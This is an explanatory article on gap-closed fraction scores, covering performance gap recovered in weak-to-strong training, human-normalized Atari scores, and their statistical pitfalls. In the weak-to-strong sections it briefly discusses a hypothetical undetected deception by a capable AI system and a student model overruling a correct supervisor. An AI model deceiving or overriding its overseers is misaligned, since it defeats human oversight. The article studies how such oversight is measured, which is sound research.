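# Fraction-of-gap-closed scores as measures of progress in AI alignment

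## How a gap-closed score is built and why alignment research uses it

A gap-closed fraction is the share of the distance between a starting score and a target score that a method covers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often use such fractions to report progress. For example, a paper may report that a training method closed 80% of a gap, or that a simplified model of a neural network preserves 90% of the network's behaviour. The percentage is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the underlying problem may count as solved only when it is solved completely, and because the cases that matter most have no known correct answers to check against.

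### The three numbers

The calculation needs a floor, a result and a ceiling. The floor is the score that counts as zero progress, such as the score of a model before any training on the task. The ceiling is the score that counts as complete success. The result is the score that the method under test reaches. Then:

gap-closed fraction = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a model classifies sentences correctly 60% of the time before training and 90% of the time after training on correct labels. A new method that doesn't use those labels brings the model to 84%. It closes 24 points of the 30-point gap, so its score is 24/30, or 0.80. Counting mistakes gives the same score, because training on correct labels reduces mistakes by 30 per hundred sentences and the new method reduces them by 24.

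A result at the floor scores 0 and a result at the ceiling scores 1, but the fraction can fall outside that range. With the same floor and ceiling, a result of 57% gives −0.10 and a result of 93% gives 1.10. If the floor and ceiling are equal, the fraction is undefined, and if they are nearly equal, small measurement errors change it greatly.

The fraction depends on the chosen floor and ceiling. In the earlier example, an accuracy of 84% gave a fraction of 0.80 with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 90%. If the ceiling is a perfect score instead, the fraction drops to 24/40, or 0.60. If the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor is 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two labels, the fraction rises to 34/40, or 0.85. Alignment papers make different choices. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) sets the ceiling at the accuracy a particular model reaches when trained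 on correct labels, so a model with a fraction of 1 can still make many mistakes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect benchmark score as the ceiling. A fraction of 0.80 therefore means something different in each paper, and readers need the raw scores to compare the results.

### Stretching, shifting and bending the scale

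The fraction does not depend on the units of the score. If every score s becomes a·s + b, the b cancels in both subtractions and the a cancels in the division. For example, a heater that warms a room from 10 °C to 18 °C, toward a target of 20 °C, has covered 8 of the 10 degrees, or 0.80 of the gap. In Fahrenheit the three readings are 50, 64.4 and 68, and 14.4/18 is again 0.80. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give this property as the mark of an interval scale, on which the zero point and the unit are arbitrary but the ratio of any two intervals is fixed. For the same reason, the fraction is the same whether a researcher records accuracy or error rate, or marks a test out of 1 or out of 100.

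Rescaling the scores nonlinearly, so that equal steps become unequal, does change the fraction. The most important nonlinear scale for test scores is the log-odds, also called the logit. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers per wrong one, p/(1 − p) for an accuracy of p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has about 0.41, 97% about 3.48 and 99.9% about 6.91. A percentage point of accuracy changes the log-odds much more near 100% than near 50%. For example, going from 97% to 99.9% raises the odds from about 32 correct answers per mistake to 999.

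If a method reaches 97% accuracy where the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 99.9%, it closes 37 of the 39.9 percentage points between them, a fraction of 0.93. In log-odds, it closes 3.07 of 6.50 units, a fraction of about 0.47. The table compares this case with the sentence-classification example.

| Floor | Result | Ceiling | Fraction in accuracy | Fraction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
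| 60% | 97% | 99.9% | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The second method looks more successful in accuracy, but the first looks more successful in log-odds. This reversal cannot happen between two methods on one task with the same floor and ceiling, because higher accuracy always means higher log-odds. It can happen when people compare fractions across tasks, which is one of the main things they want the fraction for.

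One reason to compute the gap-closed fraction in log-odds is that it can then be compared across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a separate slope for each benchmark. If the S-curve is the standard logistic one, the log-odds of a score equal slope × (capability − difficulty). The slope and difficulty then cancel in the gap-closed formula, leaving the share of the capability distance covered, which is the same on every benchmark. The fraction in accuracy varies with the benchmark. For example, if the floor, result and ceiling models have capabilities 0, 1 and 2, the method has covered half the capability distance, but the fraction in accuracy is 0.68 on an easy benchmark (difficulty −1, slope 1) and 0.32 on a hard one (difficulty 3, slope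 1). The S-curve is only an approximation, and it fits worse on multiple-choice tests, where guessing keeps scores well above zero.

A related argument is that the last few points of accuracy take much more computing power to gain than the earlier ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) idealizes a test question as a series of small predictions that must all be correct. When mistakes are rare, the error rate is then roughly proportional to the model's loss, its average prediction error. Loss falls slowly as developers use more computing power for training, and on one standard estimate of the trend, each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much. Cutting errors from 40% to 3% takes 3.7 halvings, and cutting them from 3% to 0.1% takes another 4.9. On a scale that counts halvings, the method at 97% accuracy has therefore covered only 43% of the distance,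 although just 2.9 percentage points of accuracy remain.

Accuracy can still be the right scale. It counts correct answers exactly, and someone for whom every mistake does the same harm should care about the share of mistakes avoided. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish within a tolerable error rate. The first engineer has little left to gain as accuracy nears 100%, while the second keeps benefiting from every further cut in the error rate. The right scale therefore depends on what people value, which can't be determined from the benchmark.

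Problems arise when a reader treats the accuracy as a measure of something else, such as how capable or honest a model is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in conviction as the step from 6 to 7. If the numbers only give an order, any increasing transformation of them represents the facts equally well, so the ratio of two gaps can take almost any value between 0 and 1. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that researchers start from a relation such as "system A is at least as capable as system B on this set of tasks", check that it is transitive and holds up across repeated tests, and claim only the type of scale justified by the axioms that pass.

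Data can be of limited help. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) fits a line relating six AI systems' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to their scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The line's slope depends on whether the scores are expressed as raw percentages or log-odds. With six systems, the log-odds fit has only about a 6% chance of detecting a departure from a simple shift between the two exams, if the true departure is as large as the one observed.

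The choice between accuracy and log-odds matters for alignment because it affects how much credit partial success receives. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so as the ceiling approaches 100%, the fraction of the gap closed in log-odds shrinks towards zero for any result short of perfect, however high its accuracy. The same result still gets partial credit when the gap is measured in accuracy.

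Fogelson and colleagues also give an alignment example in which the score is the wrong quantity to track. Suppose a benchmark records how often a model misbehaves, and more capable models do more damage per incident. Expected harm is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the damage per incident. If each year researchers halve the rate but the damage per incident triples, the benchmark shows steady progress while expected harm grows by half annually.

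### Why alignment researchers want the number

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, illustrate why with a future AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. People cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Training the system by rewarding good answers runs into the same problem, because people would sometimes reward bad ones. The target setting of the research is overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check.

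The target setting lacks ground truth, meaning labels or answers known to be correct independently of the method under test. Without it, a researcher cannot measure how often the system is right, and so cannot tell whether a new oversight method has helped.

Researchers usually get around this by building a smaller version of the problem on tasks where ground truth exists and withholding it from part of the experiment. One model or group of people plays the overseer who knows too little. The experimenters, who have the answers, measure how well the overseen system does and compare that with how well it could have done with the answers available. The difference between the two scores is a proxy gap, which stands in for the gap that can't be measured in the target setting. A gap-closed fraction is the share of the proxy gap that a method removes.

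One reason to report a fraction instead of the plain score is that tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. A gain of four points is most of what is available when the gap is five points wide, but a minor improvement when it is forty. Burns and colleagues wanted to study language tasks, chess puzzles and the prediction of human preferences between chatbot answers, and raw accuracies on such different tasks are not directly comparable. Dividing each gain by the gap puts the results on a common range, but equal fractions on different tasks do not necessarily mean equal progress, because a nonlinear scale can distort them.

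Gap-closed scores also let researchers test ideas quickly. Burns and colleagues note that their design works with any pair of weaker and stronger models and needs no human participants, so a researcher can try an idea, get a number and try another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have AI agents try the ideas instead. They chose a problem with a gap-closed score because it is "outcome-gradable", meaning that a measurement settles whether an attempt succeeded, and they say that most alignment research is not. Their models are small enough that each training run takes less than two hours. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as a model giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, from problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. The score therefore also influences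 which problems people work on, since researchers and AI agents can make many quick attempts at a problem that yields a number.

### Two doubts

Researchers need ground truth to compute any of the three numbers, and they often need it twice for the ceiling, because they train a model on the correct answers and then grade it against them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such answers will not exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and say that they use the answers for scientific and evaluation purposes. That is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it means that nobody can compute the corresponding fraction in the target setting. A high fraction in the laboratory supports a conclusion about that setting only as far as the two gaps resemble each other, and the fraction does not measure that resemblance.

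The other doubt is that the formula gives credit in proportion to the share of the gap closed, which may not suit alignment. Proportional credit seems right for most engineering, since a translation program that avoids 80% of its avoidable mistakes is a better program. But if a single undetected deception by a very capable AI system could do irreversible damage, a method that closes 90% of the gap might deserve much less than 90% of the credit, and perhaps none. Burns and colleagues expect high-stakes uses to demand extremely high reliability, and they do not think good benchmark results alone can establish it.

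Several kinds of research test these doubts. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model supplies the labels for a more capable one, and researchers call the fraction "performance gap recovered". Automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose and run experiments, try to improve a gap-closed score. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the percentage describes how much of a network's behaviour remains when a simpler reconstruction replaces part of it. Two practices from outside alignment have a longer record. Researchers scale the scores of game-playing programs against those of human players, and mathematicians prove numerical partial results towards a conjecture.

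## Human-normalized scores in game-playing AI and other normalized measures

Researchers who build game-playing AI have reported gap-closed fractions for more than a decade, long enough for their colleagues to find most of the measure's faults. They usually test their agents, the programs that learn to play the games, on a set of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) made these games a benchmark for comparing agents.

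The games keep score in very different ways. According to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), scores run from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 0 to 999,900 in Chopper Command, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects how well an agent plays Chopper Command. Researchers get round this with the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The floor is the score of a program that presses buttons at random, and the ceiling is the score of a human player. Papers often give the normalized score as a percentage. Agents can exceed the human score many times over, so the ceiling is not an actual limit.

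### The tester behind "human level"

The human-normalized score became standard after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They applied it to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play from screen pixels and the game score. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings for all of them.

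The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. The random player chose an action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. Mnih and colleagues also tried a random player that acted 60 times a second. Using this faster player changed DQN's normalized score by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN far outscored the tester in all six, so the choice of random player had little effect on their conclusions.

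They defined human level as a normalized score of 75% or more, and DQN reached it in 29 games. They also described this as more than 75% of the human score, which is a different quantity. For Atlantis, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 13,463 points for random play and 26,575 for the human. An agent with 75% of the human's points would have a normalized score of only 49%, because random play earns about half of the human's points. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) gave the 75% threshold, but ZME Science overstated the result, reporting that the program had outperformed professional testers in 29 of the 49 games.

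Five years later, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* that their agent scored above 100%, the human score, in every game of a larger set of 57. They averaged six training runs per game and took the highest average reached during training as the final score. The agent passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to pass it in Skiing.

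Skiing was hard partly because the human player was good at it. The human scored −4,336.9, random play scores −17,098.1, and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play would reach only 108%. In the shooting game Assault, *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists Agent57 at 12,893%. A score of 100% therefore means near-perfect play in Skiing but is less than a hundredth of Agent57's score in Assault.

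### Changing the human anchor

The floor and ceiling are reference points that somebody chose. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the usual human scores with world records, which they found for 58 games. On the usual scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. With the records as the ceiling, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

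Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman play based on the usual anchor are misleading. That seems right if "superhuman" means better than the best people. But a record is the best result anyone has registered, often after hours of play, while an agent's score is an average over many attempts. Most good players would also do badly against the records. Neither a tester with two hours of practice nor a world-record holder is obviously the right person to put at 100%.

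Scores also depend on the rules of play. In Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after five. The 2015 tester had five minutes per episode, while many later papers gave agents 30. Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under stricter rules. The console sometimes repeated the agent's last action, which keeps the agent from memorizing a sequence of moves, and the agent got no signal when it lost a life. Rainbow's median on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

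Some researchers use another algorithm as the anchor. On Procgen, a suite of 16 tasks, papers often normalize by the score of PPO, a training method that many newer methods extend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that a few tasks then dominate the average, and recommends using each task's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead. Papers that use the same human anchor can also put it at different points on the scale. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) subtracts the human score in the numerator, which puts the human at 0 instead of 100, so a result of 50 in that paper equals 150% on the usual scale.

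### Small gaps between floor and ceiling

In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the two anchors nearly coincide. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists −16.0 for random play and −14.4 for the human, a gap of 1.6 points, so each extra point adds 62.5 percentage points to the normalized score. DQN, at −21.6, has a normalized score of −350%. An agent in *Observe and Look Further* that scores 22.3 gets about 2,400%. If the human's average had been 0.8 points higher or lower, that figure would have been about 1,600% or 4,800%.

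The same problem affects ordinary test scores. Suppose the floor is 70, the result is 71 and the ceiling is 72, so the fraction is 0.5. If each number could be wrong by half a point, the true values might be 70.5, 70.5 and 72, which gives 0, or 70, 71.5 and 71.5, which gives 1. With a floor of 40, a result of 60 and a ceiling of 80, the same errors keep the fraction between 0.475 and 0.525.

If the errors are independent, have the same standard deviation σ, and are small compared with the gap, the standard error of a fraction g is roughly:

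σ × √(1 + (1 − g)² + g²) / (ceiling − floor)

Halving the gap doubles the error. Half a point is also an optimistic value for σ, because a test needs about 8,000 questions to measure an accuracy near 71% with a standard error that small. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Giving all the models the same questions helps because some of the errors cancel.

If the human does worse than random play, the denominator is also negative, and better agents get lower scores. Some recent papers, including *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divide by the absolute value of the gap so that better agents get higher scores again. But in such a game, an agent that plays as well as the human scores −1 instead of 1.

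### Combining many games into one number

A single game can distort the mean score, which is the obvious choice when researchers want one number for a whole benchmark, as they usually do. In 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment* compared several learning methods, and one looked far better than the rest entirely because of its score in the game Zaxxon.

Games with open-ended scores influence the mean most. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), DQN has a normalized score of 1,149% in Breakout and 102% in Pong. An agent cannot score more than 21 in Pong, so even perfect play adds little to the mean. In Breakout, random play earns 1.6 points and the human 27.9, so a high-scoring agent can reach a very large percentage.

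Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with MuZero, an agent that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. The table gives some of their results on 57 games.

| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean with each game limited to 0–100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human score | 57 | 51 |

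MuZero has the higher mean and median, although it plays Venture no better than the random player. Its score of 27,469% in Beam Rider adds 482 percentage points to its mean. Matching the human in Venture would raise that mean by less than two points.

The median avoids the influence of extreme scores but ignores most of the other information. With 57 games, it is the 29th score in order, so an agent could drop to zero in all 28 games below it without changing the result. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, where agents may need hundreds of actions to find their first points. Scoring 2,500 there instead of zero doesn't raise an agent's median, because both scores are below the human score and typical medians are above 100%. The median is also easy to manipulate. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can raise it by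 tuning an algorithm for the games where its scores are near the median.

Researchers also have to choose when to divide. They can compute a fraction for each task and average the fractions, or add up the points gained across tasks and divide by the total gap. Suppose two methods are tested on task A, with a gap of 40 points, and task B, with a gap of 2.

| | Points gained on A | Points gained on B | Average of the two fractions | Share of the total gap |
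|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 10 of 40 | 2 of 2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Method 2 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Method 1 scores higher if researchers average the fractions, but method 2 scores higher if they divide the total gain by the total gap. Averaging gives both tasks equal weight, even if the gap on B is small and noisy. Dividing the totals weights each task by its gap, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same on every task. That may be reasonable for two tests scored in percent correct, but it doesn't work for Atari games, because Chopper Command would dominate the total again. A third option is the geometric mean of the fractions, though it is zero if any fraction is zero.

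### Repairs and current practice

The simplest fix is to cap each score, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. Badia and colleagues prefer this measure for judging general ability because it emphasizes games that an agent still plays worse than the human. However, capped scores don't show any progress beyond the human score. Capping can also make a gap between competitors seem to close. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if performance has an upper limit and never falls as computing power grows, the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero, even when one developer's computing power grows exponentially faster, whereas the leader may stay ahead forever on a related score with no limit.

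Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of scores pooled from all training runs on all tasks. To show how far a method still falls short, they suggest the optimality gap, the average distance below a target score, usually 1. Scores above the target count as no shortfall. When the target is 1 and no score is negative, the optimality gap equals 1 minus the capped mean.

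If an agent's eight runs have normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 4 and 50, the mean is 7.2, almost entirely because of one run. The median is 1.0, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle four scores, is 0.9. With scores capped at 1, the mean is 0.64 and the optimality gap is 0.36. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could take the agent for superhuman, about human or clearly below human.

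The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of runs along with the best, which is a weakness for safety. MuZero scored below the human in six of 57 games, about a tenth, so all of those failures could fall in the discarded quarter. Agarwal and colleagues advise also reporting the optimality gap and plotting the share of runs above each score. When they re-examined published Atari agents, the ranking changed with the choice of summary statistic. Recent agents had improved on average but seemed to do worse in the games where they were still below the human.

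Agarwal and colleagues also examined how much published comparisons might depend on chance. Training an agent takes a lot of computation, so papers usually report between three and ten runs per game. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game, and then drew small sets of those runs at random. Estimating the median score precisely would take about 50 to 100 runs. Even two sets of 100 runs from the same algorithm could have medians that differed by 20%.

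To show this uncertainty, they recommend intervals from a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a computer randomly draws a new set of runs from that game's existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. This works well with as few as ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow. The interquartile mean gives much narrower intervals than the median from the same runs.

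These intervals cover only the agent's runs. The normalization treats the human and random scores as exact, although the 2015 human scores were averages of around 20 episodes. For Atari, this mostly affects games where the human and random scores are close, such as Double Dunk. In alignment experiments, the floor and ceiling are often scores of trained models, and these scores can vary from run to run as much as the result does.

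Researchers have adopted many of these fixes. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports interquartile means, capped scores and bootstrap intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) both report interquartile means of human-normalized scores and use the software that Agarwal and colleagues released. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) still uses the older summaries, the mean and median. It cites Agarwal and colleagues as saying that both are necessary, but Agarwal and colleagues call both deficient.

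The human and random reference scores have changed less than the statistics used to summarize results. In both the 2025 and 2026 papers, these scores come from the Agent57 paper. Better averages and intervals make comparisons between agents more reliable, but they cannot show whether a score of 100% should be called "human level".

### The same fraction in physics classes and weather forecasts

Physics teachers adopted a gap-closed fraction well before Atari researchers did. In *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods* (1998), Richard Hake compared 62 introductory physics courses, whose more than 6,000 students took a test of basic mechanics before and after. He divided each course's average improvement by the largest improvement it could have made, which is 100% minus its average starting score. This normalized gain averaged 0.23 in the 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in the 48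 courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback.

Hake found almost no correlation between a class's gain and its starting score, which suggested that the measure could be used to compare strong and weak classes fairly. But in *Interpreting FCI Scores* (2005), Vincent Coletta and Jeffrey Phillips found that at three of the four universities they studied, individual students who started with higher scores tended to have higher normalized gains. A class's high gain can therefore partly reflect which students enrolled. Headroom closed, the fraction that Chen, Wen and Kirchner use for alignment benchmarks, has the same form, so it could have the same problem.

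Meteorologists use the fraction as a skill score. The floor is a simple reference forecast, such as the average weather for the time of year, and the ceiling is a perfect forecast.

### A checklist of faults

- Small denominator: the floor and ceiling are so close that measurement error can change the fraction greatly.
- Arbitrary anchor: another reasonable floor or ceiling would give a very different percentage.
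- Unequal rules: the floor, result and ceiling come from different conditions, such as different time limits.
- Dominated mean: one or two tasks with extreme scores determine the average.
- Hidden failures: a median or trimmed mean leaves out the tasks where the method does worst.
- Averaged ratios: the average of the fractions differs from the share of the total gap.
- Capping: results beyond the ceiling all count the same.
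- Exact anchors: the error bars leave out uncertainty in the floor and ceiling.
- Starting-score dependence: the fraction varies with the floor even when the method is equally good.

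## Weak-to-strong training: the original performance-gap-recovered experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) in December 2023. In their experiments, a small language model stood in for a human overseer, and a larger one, up to GPT-4, stood in for a more capable AI system. A large model trained on a small model's labels might copy the small model's mistakes, or it might draw on its earlier training and do better. PGR measures how much the large model improves on the small one.

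### Three training runs

All the models had already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which is called pretraining. The researchers then finetuned them, meaning that they gave them a shorter round of training on one task. Each PGR value needs three finetuning runs:

1. Weak supervisor: finetune a small model on correct labels for half of the training data, then have it label the other half. Its test accuracy is the floor.
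2. Strong student: finetune a large model on the small model's labels. Its test accuracy is the result.
3. Strong ceiling: finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the ceiling.

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The models came from a series with the same general design and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that Burns and colleagues describe is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

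The experiment had three settings. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the second, the models had to find the best next move in chess puzzles. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.

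The third setting was reward modelling. Chatbot developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons from ChatGPT's own training. The "correct" label is whichever answer a human labeller chose, so a PGR of 1 would mean that the strong model predicted the labellers' choices as well as a model trained directly on them, not that those choices were right.

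### Half the gap on language tasks, a tenth in reward modelling

The students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor. In chess, PGR ranged from near zero to above 40%, depending on the sizes of the student and supervisor. In reward modelling, it was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two were similar in size.

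Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how companies train chatbots, so its low score is the most worrying. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgments would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

### The confidence loss

Ordinary finetuning penalizes the student for disagreeing with the supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term in the training objective that rewards the student for standing by its own answer. On yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

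1. The student gives each question in a batch a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The training program sets a threshold so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it. It counts those as a firm yes (1) and the others as a firm no (0).
3. It mixes the supervisor's label with the student's firm answer: target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × firm answer.
4. It adjusts the student towards this target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

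Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student assigns it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.6. At the start of training α is 0, so the target is 0.3 and training moves the student towards the supervisor's answer. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original 0.8, so the student can keep an answer that differs from the supervisor's.

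The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made small students slightly worse, and it didn't help on every dataset.

Other methods worked better in the other settings. In chess, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. In reward modelling, finetuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, helped. This step also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It would have risen more with the old ceiling, but part of that rise would have come from comparing a student that had the extra training with a ceiling model that didn't.

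### What the fraction rewards

Ordinary finetuning trains the student to copy its supervisor's answers. With unlimited data, the student should copy all of them, which gives a PGR of 0. A positive PGR therefore depends on the student failing to fit some of its training labels, and on it being correct more often than the supervisor where the two disagree.

PGR also measures only the net change in correct answers. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the ceiling model answers 90. One student corrects ten of the supervisor's mistakes and copies its other answers. Another corrects twenty mistakes but gets ten questions wrong that the supervisor got right. Both students answer 80 correctly and have a PGR of 0.5, but the second overruled its supervisor ten times when the supervisor was right, which matters to anyone relying on human oversight.

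Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often student and supervisor agreed. After ordinary finetuning, students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so those students must have copied some of its errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

PGR also doesn't show when training on weak labels harms the student, because its baseline is the supervisor's performance rather than the student's performance before finetuning. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model with no finetuning.

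### How the correct answers entered the work

When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues measured how much they would gain by stopping at the peak, which they could find only by grading the student against the correct answers that also set the floor and ceiling. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points of PGR. On language tasks, it was 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels.

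"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls it cheating to use correct answers to decide when to stop training, and its main results exclude the practice. For language tasks, it used the weak labels to make that decision. The size of the effect is still a reason for caution when reading any PGR figure, because a single decision informed by correct answers can add 10 points, as much as ordinary finetuning recovered in total in reward modelling.

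Burns and colleagues also used the correct answers to help select their methods. They say they compared students with ground truth many times during development. They tried around ten alternatives to the confidence loss, such as discarding labels that the supervisor was unsure about or training on rephrased questions, and most gave little or no reliable improvement. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development to avoid choosing a method that suited only the cases they had looked at.

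That is a good safeguard against overfitting, and it makes the 80% figure more credible for those tasks, but it doesn't remove the dependence on ground truth. Someone supervising a system whose answers nobody can check would have no scores to help them choose between the same ten or so ideas.

The confidence loss has a smaller dependence, since its threshold assumes that half of the answers are yes. This is true because the researchers balanced the datasets. They note that on unbalanced data the threshold should come from the supervisor's predictions instead.

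### Two differences that probably inflate PGR

Burns and colleagues describe two main differences between their experiment and the target setting. Both probably make PGR higher than it would be there.

The paper calls the first difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models "imitation saliency." Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, because they learn from so much human writing. The strong students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the largest students copied their supervisors' errors least. The students may therefore have avoided imitation more easily than future models would.

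To test an extreme case, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, even though the supervisor was exactly as accurate as before. Real supervision wouldn't put the answer in the question, so this result is closer to a worst case than a forecast of how these methods would perform in practice.

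The experiments also used sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. The student could often ignore random errors and learn the task, but when the errors fell on the longest questions, it quickly learned the pattern of errors. PGR is therefore hard to predict from a supervisor's accuracy, and human errors are unlikely to be random.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The models' pretraining data included text by people who could already do these tasks. It probably contained science questions like those in one of the datasets, and definitely contained chess games between strong players. A student model could draw on those examples once the weak labels had indicated the task. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in anything people have written, and could be harder to bring out.

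An experiment with photographs avoided this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used networks that had been trained on images without labels.

| Student network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students recovered a good part of the gap, so leakage can't fully explain positive PGRs. The table also shows that PGR and accuracy can rank students differently. The ViT-B/8 student was more accurate and beat its supervisor by more, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much higher.

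### A replication with open models

EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PGR was positive on 21 datasets. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. Instead of accuracy, the team measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so its PGRs are on a different scale from the original ones.

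Attempts to raise PGR mostly failed. The team had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, which brought no consistent improvement. Removing suspicious labels made results worse. The confidence loss beat ordinary finetuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the evidence for an improvement is weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 on two statistical tests. This weak effect is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

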